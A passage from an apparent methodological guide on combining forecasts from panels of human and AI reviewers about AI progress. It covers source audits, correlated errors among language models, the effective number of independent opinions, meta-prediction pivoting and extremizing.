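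| Reviewer | Anthropic's internal data | METR's time-horizon tests | AI Impacts' surveys of researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 documents | | |
| B | 1 document | 1 document | |
| C | 1 document | 1 document | |
| D | | | 2 documents |
| E | 3 documents | | |
| Total | 7 documents | 2 documents | 2 documents |

Four of the five reviewers depend on data from inside one company. The exception is Reviewer D, the sceptic. An organiser who dropped D as an outlier would lose the only forecast based on the surveys. D's sources are not necessarily better, since the surveys are several years old and AI has advanced quickly since.

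The number of origins depends on how finely the organiser divides them. Benchmark scores, code output and staff surveys can go wrong in different ways, so someone could reasonably count Kwa's code figures as a fourth origin. But Anthropic collected all of these data and decided what to release. The organiser should state the rule for grouping sources and apply it to every reviewer. AI tools need their own columns, so that the table shows, for example, if A, C and E all used the same assistant to summarise their documents.

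Last, the organiser asks each reviewer what they would have answered without a particular origin. Here are some possible estimates of the chance that AI completes the projects by the end of 2028.

| Sources used | A | B | C | D | E | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 70% | 55% | 30% | 15% | 60% | 46% |
| Without Anthropic's internal data | 45% | 45% | 25% | 15% | 35% | 33% |
| Without METR's time-horizon tests | 70% | 50% | 20% | 15% | 60% | 43% |
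| Without the researcher surveys | 70% | 55% | 30% | 30% | 60% | 49% |

Leaving out Anthropic's data lowers the average by 13 percentage points, while leaving out either of the other origins changes it by only three. If Anthropic's data are sound, leaving them out discards good evidence, so 33% is not necessarily the better forecast. The organiser should publish both numbers: "The average is 46%. Four of the five reviewers relied on data from inside Anthropic, and without those data the average would be 33%."

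People are not very good at imagining that they never read something, so a forecast made before the source appeared is better evidence than one reconstructed afterwards. When the organiser expects a report, such as a scheduled benchmark update, reviewers can give forecasts shortly before it is published and again afterwards. An AI reviewer can start a fresh session without the document, but the organiser also has to keep its search tool from finding the document and check that the model's training data ended before the document came out.

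Sometimes an analyst can also leave out part of the source. Mowshowitz points out that with only Anthropic's public models, someone could argue that the Mythos model was a single jump in an otherwise unchanged pace. The unreleased models make that much harder to argue. The forum user dprkay, who redrew the chart with various models left out, found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before also fits the data quite well. Any reviewer could repeat this test, but nobody outside METR and Anthropic can repeat it with the redacted evidence.

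## Estimating how many independent opinions the panel holds

A source audit shows which reviewers' evidence has the same origin, but not how much precision the panel loses as a result. In the audit above, four of the five reviewers relied on data from Anthropic. The panel is worth fewer than five independent opinions, but probably more than one, because most of the reviewers also used other evidence. The effective number of reviewers measures this as the number of fully independent reviewers whose average would be as precise as the panel's.

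### From error correlation to an effective number

Suppose n reviewers each forecast a date. A reviewer's error is the forecast minus the true date. Over many questions, each reviewer's errors have mean zero and variance σ². The errors of any two reviewers have correlation ρ, so their product averages ρσ².

The error of the panel's average is the sum of the n errors divided by n. Squaring that sum gives n squared errors, which average σ² each, and n(n − 1) products of two different reviewers' errors, which average ρσ² each. Therefore

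variance of the average's error = (nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²) / n² = σ² (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The average of m independent reviewers has an error variance of σ²/m. The two variances are equal when m is

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation ρ is 0, five reviewers count as five independent ones, and if ρ is 1 they count as one. As the panel grows, the effective number approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ. When ρ is 0.5 the ceiling is two, so even a thousand reviewers count as slightly fewer than two independent ones.

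Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources provides as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. They focused on errors that follow bell curves and found that the upper limits on precision "tend to be remarkably low". Survey statisticians use the same formula for this equivalence when people from one neighbourhood give similar answers.

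Each extra reviewer adds less than the one before. With a correlation of 0.5, the second reviewer adds a third of an independent opinion and the sixth adds about a twentieth. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991) examines this problem.

The formula assumes that all forecasters are equally accurate. Forecasters X and Y from earlier sections typically miss by 6 and 12 months. If their error correlation is 0.5, the formula counts them as 1.33 independent forecasters, which suggests that averaging them helps. But their average typically misses by 7.9 months, so the organiser would do better to use X alone.

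The formula also assumes that every pair of reviewers has the same correlation. When the pairs differ, it still gives the right answer for an equal-weight average if ρ is the mean over all pairs, but unequal weights may do better. Suppose the four reviewers who used Anthropic's data have correlations of 0.7 with one another and 0.1 with D, the sceptic. The mean is 0.46, and the five reviewers count as 1.76 independent opinions. Raising D's weight from 20% to 43% would increase that to 2.06.

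A bias that all the reviewers share does not affect ρ, because a correlation measures how errors vary around their own mean. If each reviewer's forecasts are two years late on average, the panel's average forecast will be too, even if ρ is zero.

### A panel with one shared signal

Suppose five reviewers each have a private signal about a date and have all read the same report about it. The report and the five private signals each have an error variance of 1 year squared, so each is typically off by a year, and their errors are unrelated. Before seeing any evidence, the reviewers treated all dates as equally likely (a flat prior).

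1. Each reviewer averages the two signals, because they are equally accurate. The reviewer's error variance is (1 + 1) / 4 = 0.5.
2. Two reviewers have only the report in common, and each gives it half the weight. The product of their errors therefore averages ½ × ½ × 1 = 0.25, and ρ is 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5.
3. The effective number is 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 1.67.
4. The average has an error variance of 0.5 / 1.67 = 0.30, so it typically misses by about 6.6 months. One reviewer alone would miss by 8.5.

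Someone who could see all six signals would average them, giving the report one sixth of the weight. The error variance would be 1/6, or 0.17, and the typical miss would be 4.9 months. The panel's average gives the report half the weight, because every reviewer did, and each private signal only a tenth.

| Reviewers | Effective number | Error variance of the average | Error variance with the best use of all signals |
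|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 1.90 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

The private signals of a hundred reviewers would together be enough to estimate the date to within about five weeks. But the average of their forecasts typically misses by six months, because it includes half the report's error no matter how many reviewers join.

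The effective number therefore describes the panel's average, not everything the panel knows. In this model, five reviewers together hold as much information as three independent ones (0.5 / 0.17), but their average is only as good as that of 1.67 independent reviewers. An organiser who has only the five forecasts cannot recover the difference by reweighting them, because all five are alike. Recovering it requires some knowledge of the report itself, which the methods in the next section use. *Combining Overlapping Information* covers the general problem of combining opinions that are dependent because of shared information.

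In this model, ρ equals the weight each reviewer gives the shared signal. Suppose the report were four times as precise, with an error variance of 0.25. Each reviewer would then give it 80% of the weight, ρ would be 0.8, and the five reviewers would count as only 1.19 independent opinions. But the average's error variance would fall from 0.30 to 0.17 because the shared report would be better. A low effective number can come from a good shared source, so organisers shouldn't use it to judge the forecast's accuracy.

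### Measurements on AI models

Researchers have measured error correlations among AI models on several tasks, but only some of the tasks are forecasts.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three models for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. All the questions had already resolved, so the answers are forecasts only in a loose sense. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, used Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up, such as the number of piano tuners in Chicago.

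| Study | Task | Models | Mean error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiro | Forecasts, made after the event | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.77 | 1.2 of 3 |
| Kohli | Classifying sentences | Nine, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.39 | 2.2 of 9 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič, one model run 30 times | Fermi estimates | 15 small open models | 0.91 | 1.1 of 30 |
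| Fortuna and Bertalanič, 30 answers from different models | Fermi estimates | The same 15 | 0.59 | 1.7 of 30 |

The models in Spiro's and Kohli's studies are now old, and the open models in the third study were much weaker than the best systems of late 2026. Spiro estimates that the three forecasting models are equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones, but 1.3 is the upper limit for any number of such models (1 / 0.77). For three models, the formula gives 1.18.

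An organiser who runs one model 30 times and treats the runs as a panel gains little accuracy. Fortuna and Bertalanič collected 2.5 million answers to 529 questions and found that, on any given question, the runs of one model scattered independently around that model's usual answer, which was often wrong by a factor of a hundred or more. Averaging 30 runs therefore found the usual answer very precisely but reduced the typical error by a median of only 1.7%. Runs with no shared error on each question would have reduced it by 74% to 79%. When the runs debated with one another, the spread of their answers fell by 93%, but the shared error stayed the same.

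Using models from different companies helps only modestly. In Kohli's study, the three pairs with the most similar errors all came from different companies, and the nine models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for the best single model. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested models on true-or-false claims and read their verdicts from internal activity instead of written answers. They found error correlations of 0.36 within a family of models and 0.26 between families. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that mixing five models of similar accuracy cut the error by 6.6% compared with teams of a single model, but no mixture beat its most accurate member.

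Better models may also make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate pairs of models gave matching wrong answers more often, even when the two models came from different companies. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, which would make unrelated models agree too. The models studied are also old, and the pattern may not hold unchanged for forecasts by current ones.

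The best evidence from real forecasts comes from Metaculus's FutureEval contest, where bots using recent models forecast before the outcome is known. In summer 2026, the ten best bots nearly tied with the professionals, while the team of all 274 did far worse. Wilson adds that every team of 30 or more did worse than the top ten. In the spring contest, teams of two to ten good bots scored around −2, better than the best bot alone, which scored −4.5.

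Correlated errors alone would not make large teams worse. If reviewers are equally accurate, the error variance of their average is σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n), which falls as n grows unless ρ is 1. The summer result therefore mainly reflects the weaker bots in the large teams. It does not provide an estimate of ρ, but it shows that the formula's assumption of equal accuracy does not hold for a team of 274.

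### How much of the 0.77 comes from shared sources

Spiro concludes from the correlation of 0.77 that the three models work almost as a single forecaster. But Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. All three models face the same outcome, which links their errors even if they share no sources. Every error is negative or zero when the event happens, and positive or zero when it doesn't.

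The example of two reviewers with separate clues, from the section on averaging, shows how large this effect is. Half of the questions resolve "yes", and each reviewer's clue is right 80% of the time. On "yes" questions, a reviewer says 80% four times out of five and 20% otherwise, so the average error is −0.32. On "no" questions it is +0.32. The clues are unrelated once the answer is given, so the product of the two reviewers' errors averages 0.32², or 0.1024. Dividing by the error variance of 0.16 gives a correlation of 0.64, although the reviewers share no evidence. If they had seen the same clue, the correlation would be 1, so for this pair shared evidence can only raise the correlation from 0.64 to 1.

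The same calculation works for any two calibrated reviewers of equal accuracy whose evidence is unrelated once the outcome is known. If B is their Brier score and q is the share of questions that resolve "yes", a reviewer's error averages −B/q on "yes" questions and B/(1 − q) on "no" questions. The product of two reviewers' errors then averages

q(B/q)² + (1 − q)(B/(1 − q))² = B² / (q(1 − q))

and dividing by the error variance, which is B, gives

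ρ = B / (q(1 − q))

Spiro's three models had an average Brier score of 0.175. Spiro doesn't report how many of the 568 questions resolved "yes", but on Metaculus 30% to 33% usually do. Given that score and those rates, calibrated forecasters with entirely separate evidence would have an error correlation between 0.79 and 0.83. The measured correlation of 0.77 is no higher, so it isn't by itself evidence that the models share sources.

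It also does not show that their evidence is separate. The three models were trained on much of the same public text, and they were not well calibrated. All three overestimated the probability of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and the correlation does not capture this shared bias. Spiro also flagged 27% of the questions as ones whose answers the models had probably seen in training. On the rest, the models' average Brier score was 0.234, worse than the 0.21 that someone would get by always answering 30% if 30% resolved "yes". The calculation for calibrated forecasters is therefore only a rough guide here.

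The effective number still correctly measures how much averaging helps. With a correlation of 0.77, averaging the three models removes about 15% of the variance of their errors, whatever causes the correlation. For the reviewers with separate clues, the formula gives 2 / 1.64 = 1.22, which correctly predicts that averaging lowers their Brier score from 0.16 to 0.131. But a high ρ doesn't mean that reviewers have the same evidence. In the earlier example with two lamps, ρ is 1 even though each reviewer saw a different lamp.

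An analyst can isolate the effect of shared sources by comparing forecasts only among questions that had the same outcome. On the "yes" questions in the clue example, the two reviewers' forecasts have a correlation of 0 if the clues are separate and 1 if they are the same. Spiro's study doesn't include this comparison.

Some questions are also harder than others for everyone, and Kohli accounted for this. Kohli simulated nine judges who made each kind of mistake as often as the real judges did at each of three difficulty levels, but otherwise voted independently. Their majority would have been right about 94% of the time, compared with 72% for the real panel. Shared difficulty explained only 7% of that gap, or 14% when Kohli used ten levels. This is much better evidence of shared error than a raw correlation, although the judges were classifying sentences rather than forecasting.

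Even this method cannot distinguish a shared source from any other reason why a question misleads everyone. Fortuna and Bertalanič say their correlations could likewise come from similar training text, from the way the questions were written or from mistakes in the answer key. The organiser could determine the effect of a particular source by experiment, giving each reviewer a report for a random half of the questions and then checking how much more closely two reviewers' errors match when both had the report than when neither did.

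### What is known about human experts

Human experts make related errors too. Kallen and Cooke (2002), in *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, looked for such errors in 28 of the Delft panels, using questions with known answers. They recorded only whether each expert's median was above or below the true value. They then compared the patterns with those expected if each expert's median was too high just as often, but the experts erred independently.

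Eight experts on atmospheric dispersion, which is how released material spreads through the air, all underestimated the answers to 8 of 23 test questions. Eight independent experts with the same individual records would be expected to all underestimate fewer than one answer. The average correlation between the directions of two experts' errors was 0.55, which makes the panel worth about 1.6 independent experts. The same correlation was 0.32 among five investment managers who forecast office rents in Dutch cities, which makes them worth about 2.2.

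These figures may overstate the number of independent opinions because they use only the direction of each error, not its size. If the errors are normally distributed around zero, a correlation of 0.55 between their directions corresponds to about 0.76 between the errors themselves.

Kallen and Cooke could run the test on 26 panels, and rejected independence at the 5% threshold in 12. They remark that this is weaker evidence of dependence than many people would expect. But they also noticed that the panels where they rejected independence tended to have more test questions, and their figures show that this pattern is strong.

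| Test questions | Panels tested | Panels where the test found dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 15 | 14 | 1 |
| 15 or more | 12 | 11 |

The most likely explanation is that most of the panels had related errors that the short tests could not detect. An organiser whose reviewers pass such a test on ten questions has learned very little about whether their errors are related.

People may still be more independent than AI models, but the available comparisons are poor. Spiro cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for error correlations within human crowds, from a 2014 paper by Mannes and colleagues, and calls the models' correlation three to five times higher. The human and model figures probably don't measure the same thing. The Metaculus community's combined forecasts had a Brier score of 0.084 on Spiro's questions. By the formula above, calibrated forecasters that accurate would have errors correlated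 at about 0.4 even if their evidence were entirely separate. Individual people are usually less accurate than the community, which would make the correlation higher.

Kohli estimates that ten human answers are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the set of sentences. However, Kohli drew those answers at random from the pool of 100 for each item, so only the items could make them correlated. The estimate shows how far item difficulty alone can lower an effective number, but it would miss any tendency of particular people to make the same mistakes.

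Adding people to a panel of AI models doesn't guarantee different errors either. Spiro compared the models' average errors in five subject areas with those human forecasters made before ChatGPT existed. The two sets of errors had a correlation of 0.87. In technology, for example, both groups overestimated the chance of "yes" by 25 percentage points. Five subject areas are too few for a firm conclusion, but it would be unsurprising if models that learn from human writing also learned human biases.

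### Choosing a range when nothing has resolved

A panel that forecasts the state of AI in 2030 cannot measure its own ρ, because nobody knows the errors until the outcomes are known. Agreement between the reviewers doesn't show that their opinions are independent, since they may all have relied on one report.

The spread of the forecasts doesn't show how many independent opinions the panel holds either. If reviewers have equal error variances σ² and an error correlation of ρ, the expected variance between their forecasts is σ²(1 − ρ), because they all share the rest of the error. A small spread can therefore mean that the reviewers are accurate, or that they are inaccurate but make similar errors. Suppose five reviewers' central dates have a standard deviation of 12 months. That would fit uncorrelated errors with σ = 12 months, or errors with σ = 24 months and ρ = 0.75.

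| Assumed ρ | Effective number | Typical error of each reviewer | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 12 months | 5 months |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 13 months | 8 months |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 17 months | 13 months |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 27 months | 25 months |

All four rows fit the same five forecasts equally well. An organiser who assumes the experts are independent would expect the average to miss by about five months, but it could easily miss by two years.

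The reviewers' ranges can narrow this down if the ranges are calibrated. Suppose each reviewer's distribution has a standard deviation of three years, and their central dates have a standard deviation of two years. If the reviewers do miss by about three years, then 1 − ρ is 4/9, ρ is 0.56 and the five count as 1.6 independent opinions. But if their ranges are too narrow and they miss by four years, ρ is 0.75 and they count as 1.25. We can tell which is right only by checking their forecasts on questions that have resolved.

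Measuring ρ on short-term test questions is worth trying, but it takes far more questions than most panels ask. With ten questions, a true correlation of 0.5 between two reviewers could easily produce an estimate anywhere from −0.2 to 0.86. Kohli found that the effective number stabilized only after about 200 items. Benchmark scores from the same year are also not independent tests. Reviewers whose errors are barely correlated on next year's scores may still share one large error about 2035.

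The organiser should therefore publish results for several assumed values instead of a single estimate.

| Assumed ρ | 5 reviewers | 10 reviewers | 20 reviewers | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The source audit can help the organiser choose among the rows. Where four of five reviewers relied on one company's data, as in the example, a correlation of 0.2 is hard to defend, and 0.4 to 0.8 is more sensible. The organiser could then write: "Five reviewers answered. We assume, but have not measured, that their errors are substantially related, which would make them worth between 1.2 and 1.9 independent reviewers." In that range, doubling the panel to ten would add at most about a quarter of an independent opinion, so it would be better to look for one reviewer who uses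 different evidence.

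## Correcting for shared sources

An organiser can reduce the effect of shared sources by choosing what the reviewers read before they answer, or by combining their answers differently afterwards. The first approach needs only planning, but the second needs extra questions, past outcomes, or assumptions about what the reviewers have in common.

### Before the answers come in

The simplest remedy is for the organiser to show a report to only some of the reviewers. In the previous section's model, all five reviewers had read the same report, and each also had a private signal. Each of these six signals was typically off by a year, and the panel's average typically missed by 6.6 months.

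| Reviewers who read the report | Typical miss of the panel's average |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.4 months |
| 1 or 2 | 5.1 months |
| 3 | 5.4 months |
| 4 | 5.9 months |
| 5 | 6.6 months |

Reading the report cuts a reviewer's typical error from 12 months to 8.5. But each reader also brings the report's error into the average, and beyond two readers this outweighs the benefit of better individual forecasts. If the report were four times as precise, the best number of readers would be three. If each reviewer read a different report of the original quality, the average would typically miss by 3.8 months.

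This reasoning applies to estimates, forecasts and arguments that may be wrong, but not to the plain facts in a common evidence pack. Splitting up the reading is easiest with AI reviewers, because human reviewers will usually have read the famous reports already. The organiser can still ask each human reviewer to study a different extra source.

Recruiting from different schools of thought has a similar effect. In Duke Fuqua's *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, the decision researcher Jack Soll explains that errors cancel only if people have different information, training and perspectives. On an AI panel, one reviewer might extrapolate benchmark trends, another might start from company revenues, and a third might look at how long earlier technologies took to spread. Using AI models from several companies is a weak substitute, as Kohli's nine judges showed.

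The organiser should also ask for private information directly, because people tend not to volunteer it. *Distributed Knowledge in Crowds*, by Tausczik and Boons, draws on a large body of research showing that members of small groups focus on what they all know. It helps to ask each expert in writing, "What do you know about this that the other reviewers probably don't?" and "What would you forecast from that alone?"

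Discussion does not reliably correct a shared error. In the experiment reported in *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition* (2026), groups that started with a larger shared error made worse predictions later, and their members gave more weight to one another's opinions.

### Weighting by group of sources

After collecting the answers, an organiser who has done a source audit can weight groups of sources instead of individual reviewers. In an earlier example, five reviewers took their forecast of 70% from one report, and three others used separate evidence to forecast 40%, 30% and 20%.

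The effective number of reviewers is the number of votes the report should get, between one and five. If the five followers' errors have correlation ρ with one another and are unrelated to everyone else's, the five together should get 5 / (1 + 4ρ) votes.

| Error correlation among the five | Votes for the group | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 55% |
| 0.4 | 1.9 | 46% |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 42% |
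| 1 | 1 | 40% |

Most of the change comes from the first increase in ρ above zero, so a rough guess at ρ is often good enough. For reviewers A to E, under the correlations assumed in the previous section, the best weight for D, the sceptic, is 43%, which lowers the average from 46% to 37%.

This method assumes that every reviewer is equally accurate, so it gives more weight to reviewers who differ from the rest, even when they differ because they are wrong. D relied on old surveys, so many readers would hesitate to give D 43% of the weight. The result is more useful as a check on the plain average than as a replacement for it.

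### Asking what the others will say

A meta-prediction is a reviewer's estimate of what the other reviewers will answer on average. *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information is Shared* (Palley and Soll, 2019) uses meta-predictions to separate shared information from private information, without needing a record of past accuracy.

Suppose the report in the five-reviewer model points to the start of 2030, and the private signals point to dates that average six months later. All numbers below are months after the start of 2030.

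| Reviewer | Private signal | Forecast | Meta-prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5 | −2.5 | −1.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 11 | 5.5 | 2.75 |
| 5 | 19 | 9.5 | 4.75 |
| Average | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |

Each forecast is halfway between the report, at 0, and the reviewer's private signal. To make a meta-prediction, a reviewer reasons that the others also gave the report half the weight. The reviewer cannot see the others' private signals, and the best guess of those signals' average is the reviewer's own forecast. Each meta-prediction is therefore halfway between the report and the reviewer's own forecast.

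The organiser sees only the last two columns, but can work backwards from their averages.

1. The average meta-prediction, 1.5, is halfway between the report and the average forecast, 3. The report must therefore be at 0.
2. The average forecast, 3, is halfway between the report and the average private signal. The private signals must therefore average 6.
3. The organiser counts the report once and each private signal once, which gives (0 + 5 × 6) / 6 = 5.

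The same calculation in one line is 3 + (4/3)(3 − 1.5) = 5. The result is the best possible estimate, the one someone who saw all six signals would make. Palley and Soll call the method "pivoting" because it moves the average away from the meta-predictions.

The multiplier of 4/3 is right only for five reviewers who give the report half the weight. With ten such reviewers it would be 1.64, and it would approach 2 as the panel grew. An organiser who doesn't know how much weight the reviewers gave to shared information can use Palley and Soll's "minimal pivot", which sets the multiplier to 1. *Neutral Pivoting* (Rilling, 2024) recommends 2 instead.

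| Rule | Estimate in this example | Typical miss over many such questions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 3 | 6.6 months |
| Minimal pivot | 4.5 | 5.0 months |
| Best multiplier, 4/3 | 5 | 4.9 months |
| Neutral pivot | 6 | 5.4 months |

Rilling's proof that the neutral pivot's expected squared error never exceeds the plain average's holds only as the crowd becomes very large. With five reviewers whose private signals are each four times as precise as the report, the neutral pivot's error variance would be about 7% larger than the plain average's. The minimal pivot is safer for a small panel.

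### How well meta-predictions have worked

Palley and Soll tested pivoting with biased coins. All participants saw the same set of flips of a coin, and many also saw extra flips. They then predicted the number of heads in 100 new flips and the average of the other participants' predictions. Another test used grocery prices.

Rilling reanalysed these data alongside other experiments and included a later method by Cem Peker called "surprising overshoot". This method compares the share of forecasts above the average forecast with the share of meta-predictions above it. In the example, two of the five forecasts are above 3 but only one of the five meta-predictions is, which suggests that the average is too low. The method then picks 5.5, the forecast that one in five forecasts exceed.

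The table shows how much each method reduced the plain average's error (the root of the mean squared error).

| Task | Minimal pivot | Neutral pivot | Surprising overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins, everyone has private flips | 29% | 30% | 30% |
| Coins, only some people have private flips | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| Coins, some people share the same extra flips | 8% | 8% | 13% |
| Grocery prices | 7% | 13% | 7% |
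| Calories in pictured food | 5% | 9% | 4% |

The third row most closely resembles an AI panel in which several reviewers follow a second report that the others haven't read. In that row, the extra flips were not separate evidence, and none of the improvements was statistically significant. The crowds in the table were also larger than a small panel, with 46 to 125 people. Surprising overshoot is the least suitable method for a small panel because it can only return one of the forecasts, and five reviewers' forecasts may be years apart.

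Palley and Soll found that participants' forecasts and meta-predictions were both too close to 50 heads, perhaps because people expect coins to be fair. As a result, the minimal pivot helped most with nearly fair coins and least with very biased ones.

*Incentives for self-extremized expert judgments to alleviate the shared-information problem* (Peker, 2022) proposes rewarding everyone for the accuracy of the average, without asking for meta-predictions. Reviewers who understand the problem should then give more weight to their private evidence. In the five-reviewer model, they could each give the report a weight of one sixth instead of one half, and the plain average would be 5. In coin experiments, people with private flips did shift towards them on average. But an organiser who asks about 2035 would have to wait years to pay such rewards, and the answers would no longer be the reviewers'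 real forecasts.

Meta-predictions depend on reviewers knowing what evidence they share. In the experiments, the researchers decided which flips everyone saw, but evidence about AI isn't labeled as shared or private. Suppose the five reviewers wrongly believe that the rest of the panel relies on an old survey with late dates, and their meta-predictions average 9 instead of 1.5. The formula then gives 3 + (4/3)(3 − 9) = −5, which moves the estimate eight months earlier even though the private evidence pointed to later dates.

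If reviewers don't realise that the others have read the report, they may expect the others to agree with them. The average meta-prediction then equals the average forecast, so the correction is zero. An organiser can reduce both mistakes by locking the private answers, circulating everyone's source lists without the forecasts, and then asking for meta-predictions.

*Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* (Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues, 2025) shows how much one extra question can achieve in theory. In its example, the quantity is the sum of one signal that everyone sees and one private signal for each expert, and each signal is zero on average. If the common signal is 2 and three experts' private signals are 1, 3 and −1, their forecasts are 3, 5 and 1. If the first expert is asked to predict the second's forecast, the answer is 2, which reveals the common signal. The organiser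 can then subtract it from each forecast to find the private signals and calculate the exact total, 2 + 1 + 3 − 1 = 5. The result requires the experts to know how all the signals are distributed and who sees which. In more complicated cases, they also have to reason about what others believe about others.

### Extremizing depends on the overlap

Extremizing an average means moving it further from 50%. The earlier example of two reviewers who both said 80% showed that this helps when experts have different evidence but not when they have the same evidence. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) works out how far to move the average when the evidence partly overlaps.

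In their "partial information" model, many small pieces of evidence count for or against an event, and the event happens if the total is positive. Each forecaster sees the sum of some of the pieces. Suppose each of n forecasters sees a share d of all the evidence, and any two have a share λ of theirs in common. The organiser converts each probability to a z-score, which is the point on a standard bell curve with that much probability below it, and averages the z-scores. The organiser then multiplies the average by

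m √(1 − d) / √(1 − dm), where m = n / (1 + (n − 1)λ)

and converts the result back to a probability. Here m has the same form as the effective number of reviewers, with the overlap λ in place of the error correlation. The table applies the formula to five reviewers who all say 70% and each see a tenth of the evidence.

| Overlap between any two reviewers | Right answer |
|---|---|
| 100% | 70% |
| 80% | 74% |
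| 50% | 82% |
| 20% | 95% |
| 0% | More than 99.9% |

Suppose the five reviewers have all seen the same evidence, but the organiser assumes an overlap of 20% and announces a forecast of 95%. Such events happen only 70% of the time. Correcting the average worsens the organiser's expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.27, which is worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%.

Source audits of AI panels are likely to find a lot of overlap, which is the reason to avoid extremizing their averages. At 80% overlap, the right adjustment is only four percentage points, and overconfidence among the reviewers could easily cancel it. Caution alone doesn't justify leaving the average unadjusted, because keeping it at 70% when the right answer is 95% worsens the Brier score as much as moving it to 95% when the right answer is 70%.

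Satopää and colleagues tested the model on 123 questions about world politics, using forecasts by 44 superforecasters. They estimated the overlap in information from the forecasts themselves, since similar forecasts suggest similar information. Their method had a Brier score of 0.123, against 0.132 for the plain average. Each question had at least 17 forecasts, and five would give a much rougher estimate of the overlap. They note that teams of superforecasters often need little or no extremizing, because the members are well informed and share what they know.

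### Bayesian models of what reviewers share

A Bayesian model can specify which evidence the experts share, and it sometimes moves the average in the opposite direction. In *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017) distinguish prior information that everyone has, private information, and information that all the experts have but the organiser lacks. They measure extremizing from the base rate instead of from 50%. In a city where it rains on 10% of days, a forecast of 40% is more extreme than one of 30% because it is further from the base rate.

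Suppose two experts forecast whether a safeguard will stop the next attack. Before seeing any tests, both consider every success rate equally likely. Each expert then sees the results of two tests. By Bayes' rule, an expert who sees two successes forecasts 75%, and one who sees a success and a failure forecasts 50%.

| What the two experts saw | Their forecasts | Average | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
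| Four separate tests, all successes | 75%, 75% | 75% | 83% |
| One test in common and one each, all successes | 75%, 75% | 75% | 80% |
| The same two tests, both successes | 75%, 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Four separate tests, three successes | 75%, 50% | 62.5% | 67% |
| One success in common, then a success and a failure | 75%, 50% | 62.5% | 60% |

In the last row, both experts counted the shared success, so the average gives it too much weight. Correcting for this moves the average back toward the starting point of 50%, an adjustment Lichtendahl and colleagues call "anti-extremizing". The last two rows have the same forecasts but need corrections in opposite directions.

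To use such a model, the organiser has to know the prior and how much evidence each expert saw, alone and in common. The organiser can instead estimate the adjustments from past forecasts, as Lichtendahl and colleagues did with large data sets on loan defaults and defective used cars, where thousands of outcomes were known. *Combining Overlapping Information* covers models for yes-or-no evidence and for bell-curve errors, but these also require the organiser to specify how the experts' information overlaps. An AI panel's source audit can list the shared documents but can't show how many tests each one is worth.

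### Rules for the worst case

A robust aggregation rule does reasonably well however the evidence is distributed, within some limits. Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, assume roughly that each expert's evidence is worth less the more evidence one already has. This excludes cases like the two lamps from an earlier section, where each clue is useless without the other. They measure a rule by the share of the possible improvement over the prior that it is guaranteed to achieve. With five experts, the guarantees are as follows.

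| Rule | Guaranteed share of the possible improvement |
|---|---|
| Follow one expert at random | 20% |
| Plain average | 34% |
| Best possible rule without knowing the prior | At most 36% |
| Average, moved away from a known prior | 41% |

The plain average is therefore close to the best available rule for an organiser who doesn't know the prior. An organiser who does know the prior should place the estimate about 1.5 times as far from it as the average is. With ten experts the factor is about 1.6, and it never exceeds 1.73. This adjustment is a compromise, so if five experts all had the same evidence, it would overshoot and lose 28% of the improvement that the plain average would achieve.

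The rule's result depends heavily on the prior, and questions about AI have no agreed prior. Reviewers A to E average 46%. The rule would raise this to 54% if the prior were 30%, but lower it to 39% if the prior were 60%.

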